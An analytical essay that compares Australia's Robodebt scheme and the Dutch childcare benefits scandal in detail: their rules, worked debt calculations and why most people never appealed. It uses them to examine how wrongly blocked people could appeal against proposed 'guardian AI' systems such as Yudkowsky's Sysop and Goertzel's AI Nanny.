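# What Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal imply for appeals against a guardian AI

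## What were the two scandals, and what is a guardian AI?

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that demanded welfare repayments from hundreds of thousands of people, using a calculation that had no legal basis. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (the *toeslagenaffaire*), the tax authority's benefits office told tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare support and treated many of them as fraudsters. The Dutch scandal lasted longer than Robodebt and affected fewer people, but the sums were often ruinous. People in both countries had a right to appeal throughout, and some used it, but the demands continued for years.

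Writers on AI safety have proposed systems that would police people on a far larger scale. A *guardian AI* is such a system, a highly capable AI with limited authority to prevent dangerous acts anywhere in the world. It will sometimes stop the wrong person or forbid the wrong thing, and someone will have to review the complaint. The two scandals are evidence of how many wrong decisions review can find and correct, and how fast.

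### Robodebt

Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, pays less to people who earn more, so many recipients with part-time or casual work have to report their earnings every fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, checked those reports against tax office data by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights (income averaging). Where the averaged figure was higher than the reported one, the person had to explain the difference. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou 2024), a speech by the judge who headed the tribunal that heard the appeals, says the department assumed an overpayment if the person did not reply or gave an explanation it did not accept. It then raised a debt and added a 10 per cent "recovery fee", on the further assumption that the recipient was at fault. It deducted money from the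 benefits of people who still received them. Others had to agree to a repayment plan, and many lost their tax refunds or heard from debt collectors. In most cases no official took part in this process.

The demands reached back to the financial year 2010–11. The department ran a pilot in 2015 and opened the online version in September 2016, which had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of that year. The government carried on until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. Kyrou dates the end of the scheme to June 2020. That same year, the government settled a class action and cut every debt based on averaging to zero. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), then spent about ten months investigating how the scheme had happened. It found that averaging, as the department used it, neither gave accurate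 results nor complied with the Social Security Act. An anti-corruption body also investigated, and found that a former deputy secretary had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about government, during a 2017 inquiry. The Canberra Daily reported that the body did not refer this finding to prosecutors.

Published totals for Robodebt differ because they count different things. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment approving the class action settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis. This is the largest total, and it includes demands that were never paid. The government collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 people, a sum newspapers usually round to "more than A$750 million". The government first described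 the total cost of the settlement as A$1.2 billion. ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure* breaks this down into A$112 million in compensation, A$398 million in dropped debts and A$721 million in refunds, so the total combines money the government paid out with money it never received. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims, presumably because it defines harm more broadly. For a question about appeals, the useful number is 433,000, because each of those people had a demand they could have challenged.

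### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. The benefits office pays it in advance, based on estimates, and settles the account afterwards, so it can later ask for money back. From about 2005 until 2019 it applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent whose payments or proof fell slightly short lost the whole year's benefit. A family with children in childcare several days a week could be told to repay tens of thousands of euros.

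Many of these parents had made a minor mistake, or none. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", 2024), the report of an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, concludes that the benefits system had stopped distinguishing between fraud and error. The law made people responsible for the accuracy of complicated data, errors were easy to make, and anyone who made one was labelled a fraudster. The inquiry also found that risk-based checks singled out certain groups as possible fraudsters more often than others, in breach of their rights to privacy and equal treatment.

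The highest court for benefit cases abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019. A parliamentary committee published a first report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. On the day Australia's Federal Court approved the Robodebt settlement, the opposition politician Bill Shorten (2021) contrasted that resignation with the situation in Australia, where no minister had lost a post over the scheme. The Dutch state later set up a recovery operation to assess and compensate the parents.

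The Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry found that cabinet and parliament had failed, the benefits office had acted unlawfully, and the administrative courts had ignored harrowing cases they knew about. It warned that without new safeguards the same thing could happen again tomorrow. For years, judges at the top of the Dutch appeal system endorsed the rule that had ruined the parents who came before them. In Australia, by contrast, many people who reached a tribunal found a member who doubted the government's method.

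### The route of an appeal

An appeal in either country starts with the agency that made the decision and moves outward.

| Step | Australia, during Robodebt | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal review by an officer of the department | Objection (*bezwaar*) to the benefits office |
| 2 | Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), first tier | District court |
| 3 | AAT, second tier | Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State (final) |
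| 4 | Federal Court, on questions of law only | |
| 5 | High Court, with that court's permission | |

Members of the AAT, a tribunal, looked at the facts afresh and could replace the department's decision with their own, whereas a Federal Court judge could only decide whether the tribunal had got the law wrong. According to Kyrou, the tribunal held first-tier hearings in private with only the applicant present, and did not publish the results. At the second tier, both sides had to appear and decisions were usually public. (The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the AAT in October 2024.) The Dutch appeals system has fewer levels, and cases reach a judge sooner. Final appeals over benefits go to the judicial division of the Council of State, a body that also advises the government on legislation.

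On either appeal route, if the law or the agency *suspends* a demand during the appeal, the agency cannot collect the debt until the reviewer has decided. Without suspension, the person has to pay while the appeal continues, possibly for years, with money taken from each benefit payment. Suspension shifts the burden of a slow review from the appellant to the agency, which gives the agency a reason to want the case decided quickly, though it does not correct errors. However, automatic suspension also lets a person who does owe the money appeal just to put off paying.

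Under general Dutch administrative law, an objection or appeal does not automatically suspend a decision. If the agency will not wait, the person has to ask a judge for an interim order. In Australia, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that staff not start or continue recovering a debt while it is under review or in dispute, unless a law expressly authorises them to. It also said people should have ample opportunity to challenge a proposed debt before it goes to collection.

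### The guardian AI proposals

The earliest and most sweeping proposal is the "Sysop" in Yudkowsky's (2001) *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design study for an AI that reliably acts for the good of humans. The Sysop is a superintelligent AI that acts as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. Yudkowsky proposed it because he expected that, if separate powers each had their own AI, one would sooner or later attack the others, or seal itself off behind perfect defences and torture its own inhabitants. The Sysop would do whatever people asked, within rules that would prevent anyone from killing another person, taking more than their share of resources, or copying someone's mind into a computer against their will.

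Enforcement in this scenario is instant and comes before the harm. Yudkowsky imagined that people could do anything with the matter they own, but someone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error. He called the image childish and offered the scenario as a guess about what a benevolent AI would choose. The scenario has no procedure for a person who thinks the error is mistaken. There is also no obvious human to ask, because in Yudkowsky's scheme the AI, rather than its programmers, decides even whether to have a Sysop.

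The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more modest and temporary system in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). It would be somewhat smarter than humans and would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to build much more powerful AI safely. The nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance, online and physical, control a huge force of robots, and have links to building systems, factories and self-driving cars. Its orders would be to prevent any technology that threatened its mission, work towards ending disease and scarcity, and hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. A 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, developed the idea and allowed for a version that would hold off much more powerful AI permanently.

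Two of the nanny's built-in goals come close to a right of complaint. One is a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. This protects majorities, but not an individual who is wrongly stopped from running a laboratory, for example. The other is a mandate to be open-minded when "intelligent, thoughtful humans" suggest that the nanny has misread its goals. This provides only the internal review step of the appeal ladders. The system that made the decision considers the objection, with no deadline and no outside body to overrule it. Goertzel conceded that the nanny might also misinterpret the open-mindedness goal, but defended the plan as better than the alternatives.

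Both writers responded to the worry about unchecked power by arguing that humans abuse power because of how human psychology evolved, and that an AI need not share that psychology. Even if they are right, a benevolent system can still use a bad formula or an incorrect record, and the person affected needs a correction just as much as if the motive had been bad.

A third version, the thought experiment known as the High-tech Panopticon, keeps humans in the enforcement chain. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. When something looks suspicious, the video goes to a human officer, who can question the wearer, send a drone or a police unit, and eventually have the person arrested. The scenario supposes that some future technology lets ordinary people commit acts of mass destruction, and the system is meant to catch anyone who starts preparing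 one. Officers are closely monitored to prevent abuse, and in one variant a random panel of citizens watches the footage before the authorities see it. These checks come before an arrest, and the scenario describes no appeal for someone arrested by mistake.

Suspension during an appeal would also be much harder to grant for a guardian AI's block than for a debt. A government that pauses collection of A$2,000 during a tribunal's review loses very little if the debt turns out to be real. But if a guardian AI lifts its block on a suspected weapon during a review, it provides no protection against that weapon until the review ends.

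### Why compare them

In all of these systems, one mechanism can act on millions of people with almost no extra work per person, while each challenge takes up a reviewer's time. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the Australian department's internal reviews, told the Royal Commission that the AAT made about 13,000 decisions a year, too many for her branch of 400 people to read, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling*. At that rate, the tribunal would have needed 33 years to decide appeals from all 433,000 people with an unlawful debt, even if it had no other cases.

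Whether it would have needed to hear them all depends on the kind of mistake. A *one-off error* lies in the facts of a single case and can only be found by looking at the person's file. For example, the tax office may have attached someone else's wages to it. A *shared error* lies in a rule or method and makes many decisions wrong in the same way. Income averaging was a shared error, so one ruling against it could in principle have been enough to cancel the unlawful debts of all 433,000 people, if somebody had applied the ruling to those who never appealed. The term for such problems in Australian law is now "systemic issues", and Kyrou explains that the president of the new tribunal must report them to ministers and agencies.

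A guardian AI could make both kinds of mistake. It might wrongly class a standard step in vaccine research as weapons work and shut down every laboratory that uses it, or it might confuse one chemist with another. One successful appeal could reopen all the laboratories if the ruling applied to all of them, but a reviewer would need to examine each case of mistaken identity separately.

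## How did the two systems produce so many wrong demands?

Both governments paid benefits first and checked them later, and both made recipients prove that the payments had been correct. When proof was missing, the Australian system used the recipient's average income instead, while the Dutch benefits office concluded that the parent had been entitled to nothing.

### How Robodebt found people and contacted them

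The Department of Human Services had been comparing benefit records with employers' wage reports since 2004. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017) reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that the comparison found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff had time to investigate only the 20,000 or so that looked most likely to be overpayments. A compliance officer asked the person for payslips and, if none came, used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Guidelines allowed officers to average an annual figure only after they had tried every other way of finding out what the person had earned.

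Robodebt dropped the request to the employer and removed most of the officers. From July 2015, staff worked through 100,000 cases by hand using the new method, before the online system took over. The department expected to make about 783,000 checks in 2016–17, about 39 times the old number. In the weeks before Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers. Officers had once taken a year to get through that many cases, and Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that the department wanted to raise a usual year's worth of cases each week.

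The way records were matched changed very little. The department sent the tax office a file of names, birth dates and addresses, and the tax office returned the income that employers had reported for those people. Software discarded trivial differences, such as a company name without "Pty Ltd", and ranked the rest by risk. Some harmless differences got through. For example, a person who had declared wages from "Maccas" could seem to have hidden a job at McDonald's. Previously, an officer would have cleared this up by talking to the person or searching the business register.

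The system then sent a letter asking the person to "confirm" their income online within 21 days. Until 20 January 2017, the letter gave no phone number. Many of these people had left the benefit system years earlier, so letters went to old addresses or to online accounts they had no reason to open.

Those who did go online saw the annual totals from the tax office. They could replace these with fortnightly amounts, but the form did not make clear why that mattered. A casual security guard, whom Glenn calls Mr S, confirmed the total because it was correct. The system averaged it and billed him A$3,777.43. He said he had claimed benefits only in periods when he had no work. His debt fell to zero after he asked for a reassessment and added details of his employment. Another complainant, Ms D, had payslips and a diary of her hours but could not work out how to enter them. Her debt fell from A$2,203.24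 to A$332.21 after a staff member read the payslips.

People who did not reply got a reminder. If they still did not respond, the computer calculated a debt from averaged income, added the 10 per cent recovery fee and sent a notice. Ms G said her notice came a few days before she gave birth, and she could not deal with it for five weeks because her baby was ill in hospital. By then debt collectors had the case. Payslips later reduced the debt from A$2,914.20 to A$610.07. In *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, an article for a network of community legal centres, Schneider says some private collectors had an incentive to remind people of everything Centrelink could do to them if they did not pay.

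The department could have predicted that few people would correct the figures. In its 2015 pilot, only 40 per cent of people made contact after the first letter, and half of those accepted the tax office data. So about one person in five contacted the department and wanted it to use different information.

### A worked example of income averaging

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of full-time work, loses the job, and then spends 13 fortnights on the unemployment benefit, Newstart, with no other income. They correctly report zero income each fortnight and receive the full single rate. From September 2014 the rate was A$257.80 a week, according to Pro Bono Australia's *Gap Between Pensions and Newstart Growing*, or A$515.60 a fortnight. Over the 13 fortnights they receive A$6,702.80 and are entitled to all of it.

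Averaging divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight of the year.

| | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight | Benefit actually due | Benefit due according to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights (working, no claim) | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | none claimed | none claimed |
| Last 13 fortnights (on Newstart) | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$515.60 | A$0 |

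The zero in the last column comes from the income test. Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, lists the rates that applied from March 2014. A recipient could earn A$100 a fortnight freely, then lost 50 cents of benefit for each dollar between A$100 and A$250, and 60 cents for each dollar above that. The reduction for an income of A$1,000 is therefore

0.50 × 150 + 0.60 × 750 = 75 + 450 = A$525.

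This is more than the whole payment of A$515.60, so the calculation leaves the person with no entitlement in any of the 13 fortnights. Because they had a job in the other half of the year, they have to repay all 13 payments of unemployment benefit, a false debt of 13 × A$515.60 = A$6,702.80. The recovery fee raises this to A$7,373.08.

The example assumes that the employer told the tax office the job had lasted all year. The computer spread each employer's total over the dates that employer had given, so with the correct dates it would have assigned A$2,000 to each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing to the rest, and found no debt. But employers had no particular reason to be exact about dates, which hardly matter for an annual tax. One of Glenn's complainants, Ms H, left her job in November 2010 and told Centrelink so when she claimed Newstart. Her employer's record covered the whole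 financial year, and she received a bill for A$5,874.53, which the department eventually cut to zero. A student who worked two weeks in each holiday could also appear to have had one unbroken job.

Even with correct dates, averaging fails for anyone whose pay varies while they are in work. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* cites official statistics from 2014 showing that about 53 per cent of casual workers had pay that changed from one pay period to the next. Many people also moved on and off benefits. Austaxpolicy reports that some 500,000 people started receiving Newstart during 2015–16 and 325,000 stopped, and that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income over the period of the scheme.

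Averaging sometimes worked in a person's favour by spreading undeclared income from a high-earning fortnight across the year. Glenn asked the department how many debts were too high and how many too low, and learned that it had never modelled this.

### Why averaging had no legal basis

Australian social security law bases each fortnight's payment on the person's income in that fortnight. An annual total does not show fortnightly income unless the person earned the same amount throughout the year. Averaging the annual total therefore gave the right result only by luck or when other evidence showed that the person's pay had been steady.

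The government also needed evidence that a debt existed before it could demand the money, and a person's failure to answer a letter is no evidence of what they earned in, say, March 2011. iTnews' *Federal Court bins Robodebt's defective algorithm* reported that, in a 2019 case, Federal Court judge Jennifer Davies held that the government "could not have been satisfied" that the person owed the sum it demanded. Members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals had said much the same two years earlier. The department's own guidelines for manual cases warned about the error in the worked example, in which averaging over 12 months gives an incorrect result because someone worked for part of the year and should have received the full rate for the rest.

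In practice, recipients had to disprove the debts, although only the department could legally compel an employer or bank to hand over records. When Ms H asked Centrelink to contact her former employer, whose business had changed hands several times, staff told her that this was her responsibility. The tax office asks people with simple affairs to keep records for two years, but some of the letters concerned wages from six years before. Glenn considered this unfair and recommended that the department use its powers again when people could not get the records themselves.

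Who has to prove a welfare debt is still disputed in Australia. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) describes a later case about another unlawful way of calculating income. A dissenting judge objected to recovering money without proper evidence. He warned that the majority's decision would let Centrelink reassess debts after the evidence had gone, when recipients could no longer disprove them.

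Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised in November 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing that proposal.

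Glenn's report shows how a flawed check can prolong an error. He concluded in April 2017 that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. Serena Wilson, the former deputy secretary, had misled his office about the legal advice, and his report did not address whether averaging was lawful. The government then cited the report in defence of the scheme. The department had already improved the letters, added a phone number and stopped charging the fee automatically in some cases, but it went on averaging. According to a footnote in the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission, there were 681,292 reviews in the phase that began in early 2017, so most of the reviews came after the public outcry and the Ombudsman's investigation.

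### How the Dutch office chose whom to check

The Dutch benefits office could act on a suspicion by stopping the monthly advances or by demanding back what it had already paid.

From 2013, a risk classification model helped select claims to check. This computer program had learned from earlier claims which characteristics tended to go with errors. It gave new claims and changes a risk score, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. The score did not establish that anything was wrong or set the amount of any debt.

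A second source of wrong demands was the investigation of childminding agencies, which arrange care in private homes and handle much of the paperwork. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), to pursue intermediaries suspected of helping clients commit fraud. One of its cases, CAF 11, concerned an agency in Eindhoven. The benefits office stopped paying the agency's clients before it had established whether each parent had done anything wrong. The Dutch National Ombudsman's 2017 report on the case, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("Fair play, not power play"), dealt with 232 families. In 2019 an advisory committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner concluded that the office had shown institutional bias against the parents in CAF 11.

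Parents whose benefit stopped had to keep paying for childcare or give it up, and perhaps give up their job too. If they fell behind on the bills, that could become another reason to refuse them the benefit.

### The all-or-nothing rule

The benefits office's harshest rule filled a gap in the law. The childcare act required a written contract with the provider that stated, among other things, the hourly rate, the number of hours and the child's name and date of birth. It did not specify what should happen to a parent who failed to meet one of the requirements. The Tweede Kamer inquiry traced the office's rule to a December 2009 memo by one of its employees about parents who had not paid their own share of the costs.

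In the memo, the employee argued that a parent who paid nothing could not be receiving the benefit described in the act. The act called that benefit a *tegemoetkoming*, which the dictionary defined as a partial reimbursement, and a parent who paid nothing was reimbursed in full.

Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the benefit covers 90 per cent, and the parent should pay the remaining €1,000 but does not. The childminder has then really charged only €9,000, and 90 per cent of that is €8,100. The parent's share is now €900, which is also unpaid, so the cost falls to €8,100 and the benefit to €7,290. Each round cuts the benefit by another tenth. The memo's calculation repeats until the benefit falls below €24, the smallest sum the office paid out, which takes 57 rounds with these figures and leaves the parent entitled to nothing.

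The argument goes wrong after the first round. The childminder had already received €9,000 that year. If the office had reduced the benefit to €8,100 and the parent had repaid the difference, the parent would have paid €900 of the €9,000 bill, which is the 10 per cent share the system required. No further reduction was needed, so the proper demand was for €900.

The office asked the state's lawyer for an opinion. He answered that the office had to assess the circumstances of each case, but that it could arguably set the benefit to zero for the time being if parents then had a chance to show what they had paid. The office made setting benefits to zero its general approach. The highest court for benefit cases accepted this approach in 2011, and from December 2012 also applied it to parents who could account for only part of the costs.

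Suppose that such a parent again has a yearly bill of €10,000 and a benefit of €9,000, and has receipts for all but €400 of the bill. Under a proportional rule, the parent would be entitled to 90 per cent of the proven €9,600, or €8,640, and would repay €360. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent owed the full €9,000, 25 times as much. A missing signature or a wrong date of birth on the contract could have the same result.

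A second provision, Article 26 of the general law on income-related benefits, stated that a person owes the full amount to be recovered. For years the office and the courts took this to mean they could not consider the parent's circumstances. Demands could cover several years at once and sometimes exceeded €100,000.

In October 2012 senior officials warned Frans Weekers, the state secretary responsible for the tax authority, that many parents in a case about one childminding agency would have to repay one or two times their annual salary. In December he agreed to a plan to recover only the unpaid contribution. Two days later the court ruled in the office's favour, and his officials concluded that they now had to collect everything. The Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for the childcare act, would not change it, and recovery began in June 2013. Peter Veld, then head of the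 tax authority, told the inquiry that he had delayed the recovery for a long time and had drawn the lesson that an official sometimes has to refuse.

The tax authority labelled some parents' debts as due to "intent or gross negligence" (*opzet/grove schuld*). Parents with this label could not get a payment plan adjusted to what they could afford, which made the largest debts the hardest to pay off. The authority also applied the label to people who had only made a mistake.

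### How much was due to automation?

| Stage | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to check | Computer match and risk ranking | Risk model for individual claims, officials for whole agencies |
| Judging the evidence | Mostly the online system, with staff for difficult cases | Officials |
| Setting the amount | Computer, from averaged income | A strict legal rule, usually giving the whole year's benefit |

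Robodebt was much more automated than the Dutch system, but its central mistake did not depend on computers. In the interim phase from July 2015, compliance officers calculated debts themselves and averaged the income of people who had not replied, just as the software later did. Having people do the calculations made little difference because their instructions were wrong. Automation made each extra case cheap to pursue, so the department could take on the hundreds of thousands of discrepancies it had previously left alone. These were also weaker cases, since staff had always picked the most suspicious ones first.

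Both governments had a financial incentive to demand repayments. LSJ reports that ministers expected Robodebt to collect more than A$1 billion. According to the Tweede Kamer inquiry, Dutch agencies justified their budgets partly by the sums they would recover, which gave them a reason to look for more fraud even where there was none.

The role of the Dutch risk model is more contested, mainly because of its use of nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in July 2020 that the benefits office had processed nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. The office had kept unneeded records of Dutch citizens' second nationality, used whether applicants were Dutch as an indicator in the risk model, and used nationality when searching for organised fraud. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic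 Machines* (2021) described the model as racial profiling built into an algorithm. It added that the officials who checked high-scoring claims received no explanation of the score, so they could not tell whether the suspicion was justified.

Amnesty sees the algorithm as central to the scandal, whereas the Tweede Kamer inquiry found that badly designed laws were the foundation of the misery. The dates support the inquiry's explanation for the size of the debts. The memo behind the all-or-nothing rule is from 2009, and the court first accepted the rule in 2011, two years before the model came into use. CAF 11 began with suspicion of an agency, and parents could end up in it regardless of the model's assessment of their claims. However, a rule that ruins anyone with a gap in their paperwork does most harm to the people whose paperwork the office inspects, and the model helped select those people.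 There is strong evidence that discrimination affected who suffered, but it does not show what share of the affected parents the model had selected.

The two errors also take different amounts of work to undo. An agency could use a computer to find every debt that relied on averaging and set the balance to zero. Without the all-or-nothing rule, a Dutch parent might still owe €360 instead of €9,000, and somebody has to read the receipts to work out the amount.

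## Why did most people with a wrong demand never appeal?

At most about 15 per cent of the people with an unlawful Robodebt debt can have reached the AAT while the scheme ran. The tribunal decided about 13,000 cases a year, or 65,000 between July 2015 and June 2020, and 433,000 people had these debts. The 15 per cent figure assumes that every case concerned a different person with a Robodebt debt. The true share was lower, because the tribunal also decided other disputes with the department. More people will have gone to internal review, which came before the AAT. Others, such as the security guard Mr S, asked for a reassessment and did not need to appeal once the debt was gone.

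Most parents in the Dutch CAF 11 case, for which an exact count exists, did appeal. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2018), a letter from the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, to the National Ombudsman, reports that the authority stopped the childcare benefit of 235 parents in 2014 and resumed 14 payments after checking. Of the other 221 parents, 166 (three quarters) objected and 55 did not.

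These parents had help that others lacked. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), the Ombudsman's report on the case, describes an agency director who complained repeatedly to the tax authority, and a lawyer who represented about 45 of the parents and advised many more. Parents whom the risk model had singled out had no such group to join. The CAF 11 rate is therefore probably high, and it would be unsafe to apply it to the tens of thousands of other parents.

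Most people in Robodebt never came close to reaching a tribunal that could have helped them, as the poor response to the 2015 pilot had suggested. Some did not know about the demand, or did not know it was wrong. Others knew it was wrong but gave up, and some tried to object but were turned away.

### People who did not know

Many Robodebt letters never reached the people they were addressed to. The New Daily (2023) reported that when the government dropped almost 200,000 open investigations in October 2022, about 73,000 of the people under investigation had never learned of it. These were reviews rather than debts, so nobody in this group had yet missed a chance to appeal, but the figure shows how little contact the department had with the people it was checking.

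According to Schneider, even the letters that did arrive did not tell recipients why or how the department had decided that they owed a debt. The annual income figure was usually correct, so to spot the mistake a recipient had to guess that a computer had averaged it and know that the law did not allow this. Like Mr S, some people in the pilot may have accepted the tax office's data because the annual total was right.

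In the Netherlands, people could lose the right to object to an important decision because they hadn't read a message. The Nationale ombudsman (2017) warned about this in an investigation of the government's digital message box. The time limit for objecting starts when the authority sends the message, whether or not the person opens it. The box could send an email reminder, but this helped only people who had entered an address, kept it up to date and checked their email.

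The CAF 11 parents knew their benefit had stopped but could not find out what they had done wrong. The first letter, dated 15 July 2014, told them they would receive no more childcare benefit that year. It did not mention the right to object, as it should have. A second letter, six days later, invited them to bring their evidence to a tax office counter. Many parents were abroad on holiday. The first mention of an objection came in the formal decision of 21 August, the day after the first missed payment.

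The law required the opposite order. The benefits office had to ask for the evidence, send a reminder if necessary, suspend payments only on a concrete suspicion, and end the benefit only after establishing that the parent was not entitled to it. The office told the Ombudsman that it had not asked first because parents might then "create" evidence. Van den Berg and colleagues rejected this reason because someone can forge a document at any stage.

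None of the letters specified which documents were missing. An official at one counter had looked through a couple's papers, noted that they seemed to be in order and asked colleagues to call if anything was missing. The office did not give any of the parents a second chance to add documents before it confirmed the decision. One mother who kept asking what to send got the same general checklist each time, and spent more than two years not knowing whether she was entitled to the benefit. The office later conceded that it should have given better reasons, but argued that parents could have used their own records to work out what was missing, though with difficulty.

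### People who gave up

Someone who knew that a Robodebt debt was wrong still had to prove it. Schneider cites evidence from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme that Centrelink sometimes refused to review a debt unless the person produced payslips or bank statements. The debts could also be very old. The government used to have, in effect, six years to go to court over a welfare debt. Parliament abolished that limit in 2016, the year the online system opened, so people could no longer tell how long they needed to keep their records. The Royal Commission recommended bringing the limit back.

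People who wanted to explain their case often could not settle it by phone or at a Centrelink office. The scheme generated so many enquiries that the department hired temporary staff who, Schneider writes, lacked the necessary knowledge. One witness told a Senate committee about hearing by phone that "your circumstances have changed" when they had not. The witness said, "This is you, as an individual, fighting the Commonwealth of Australia," in testimony reproduced in *Robodebt* by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2022).

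Meanwhile, the department could keep collecting. Some people felt so much pressure to pay that they borrowed the money or withdrew retirement savings early. Paying ended the letters and the calls from debt collectors, whereas an appeal might bring a refund later. For a debt of a few hundred dollars, paying could be the sensible choice even for someone who was sure the demand was wrong.

In the CAF 11 case, the Dutch office was more lenient about collection and usually let parents who objected to the demands for 2012 and 2013 postpone payment. This did little to help with their main problem, which was losing the monthly benefit. The all-or-nothing rule still required them to pay childcare bills that often came to hundreds of euros a month. Parents who kept their child in care while they waited ran up a debt to the childcare agency, which they would still owe if they lost. By November 2014,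 about half of the parents had left the agency.

Many parents who objected then waited far longer than the law allowed. The office had 12 weeks to decide on an objection and could extend this to 18. Van den Berg and colleagues counted 390 objections for the benefit years 2012 to 2014. The office overran the legal limit in 160 of them (41 per cent), by 18 months on average, and did not tell the parents about the delay. Most of the objections about 2014 had arrived by April 2015, but by July 2016 the office had decided the objections of only 92 parents.

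Officials told the Ombudsman that they had been slow to notice how many objections came from clients of one agency. After lawyers complained, they set up a special team in June 2016, which cleared most of the backlog in about six months. The office had partly blamed parents for sending evidence late, but admitted that it had caused most of the delay itself. The Ombudsman's investigators were unsympathetic, because the office had been struggling with late objections for years.

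Sending evidence did not necessarily speed up a case. The lawyer complained that officials asked for documents that she or her clients had already sent once or twice, that nobody answered her emails, and that the office decided identical cases differently. The office also demanded proof that parents had paid for childcare from September to December 2014. Many had none because the office had stopped the benefit they needed to pay the bills. Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament who pursued the scandal for years, similarly said in a Tweede Kamer debate that parents sent in papers, the office told them something was missing without saying what, and they sent in more.

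Even for parents who won, the decision could come too late. A successful objection restored the benefit only up to 1 September 2014. Parents needed a new application for the months after that date, and from 2015 onward it was too late to make one.

Even among parents who went to court, some withdrew their appeals. Schuurmans (2021), a law professor at Leiden, discussed the district courts' own study of their benefit cases and noted that appellants withdrew 21.2 per cent of appeals before the hearing and another 5.1 per cent at or after it. The figures alarmed her because Dutch administrative law is meant to be easy to use. Not all of these withdrawals were defeats, since people also withdraw an appeal when the agency gives them what they want.

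### People who were turned away

In January 2017, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported on a memo that ordered Centrelink staff not to process debt disputes in person. A Parliament of Australia inquiry into Robodebt cited the report. The order removed the most obvious alternative for people who, like Ms D, could not use the online form.

After their benefit stopped, Dutch parents could have protected their claim for the rest of 2014 by applying again. But the computer system rejected any application that started on 1 September, because it had already recorded that date as the end of the old claim. The office said an application starting on 2 September would have worked, but the lawyer disputed this. The office had not told parents about this option because it doubted their existing claims, and staff had instructions to promise nothing. Another parent followed an official's advice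 to file a request for revision instead of an objection. The office took years to reject the request.

Legal aid could have helped with such traps. Dutch people on low incomes can apply to the Legal Aid Board for a subsidised lawyer. The board normally assumed that people could handle an objection in a tax matter themselves, unless the case was unusually complicated. *Rechtsbijstandsverlening in kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (Verhoeven, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2023), which covers 2011 to 2021, found that the board often refused to pay for a lawyer when parents in the childcare scandal wanted to object.

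The justice minister and members of parliament had argued about this rule in February 2021, in a debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Gesubsidieerde rechtsbijstand*. Stieneke van der Graaf, an MP, said the board almost always found benefit cases too simple for a lawyer. Lawyers had told her that it still granted aid in 2012, but changed its approach in 2014 or 2015 and withdrew aid it had already approved. Another MP, Michiel van Nispen, said lawyers had to pay money back, and suggested that this might have helped keep the scandal hidden. Lawyers with many similar clients would have been well placed to notice that the same benefits rule was ruining all of them.

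The minister, Sander Dekker, replied that the rules already allowed for complicated cases, such as a repayment demand involving an agency with irregular accounts. He said he would expect many millions of applications if every objection to a tax decision came with a right to a lawyer. Van der Graaf answered that she was asking for an honest look at each case, and that the obstacle was an internal instruction rather than the law.

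Dekker's worry about numbers is reasonable for tax disputes in general, since most involve modest sums, but it is a weak reason to refuse a lawyer to someone who may have to repay a year's salary. A threshold based on the amount at stake would have separated such cases from the small ones. The complexity test was also hard for these parents to pass, because the office had not told them what their case was about. Dekker's successor expressed deep regret in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (September 2023) over how legal aid had worked for some of the parents.

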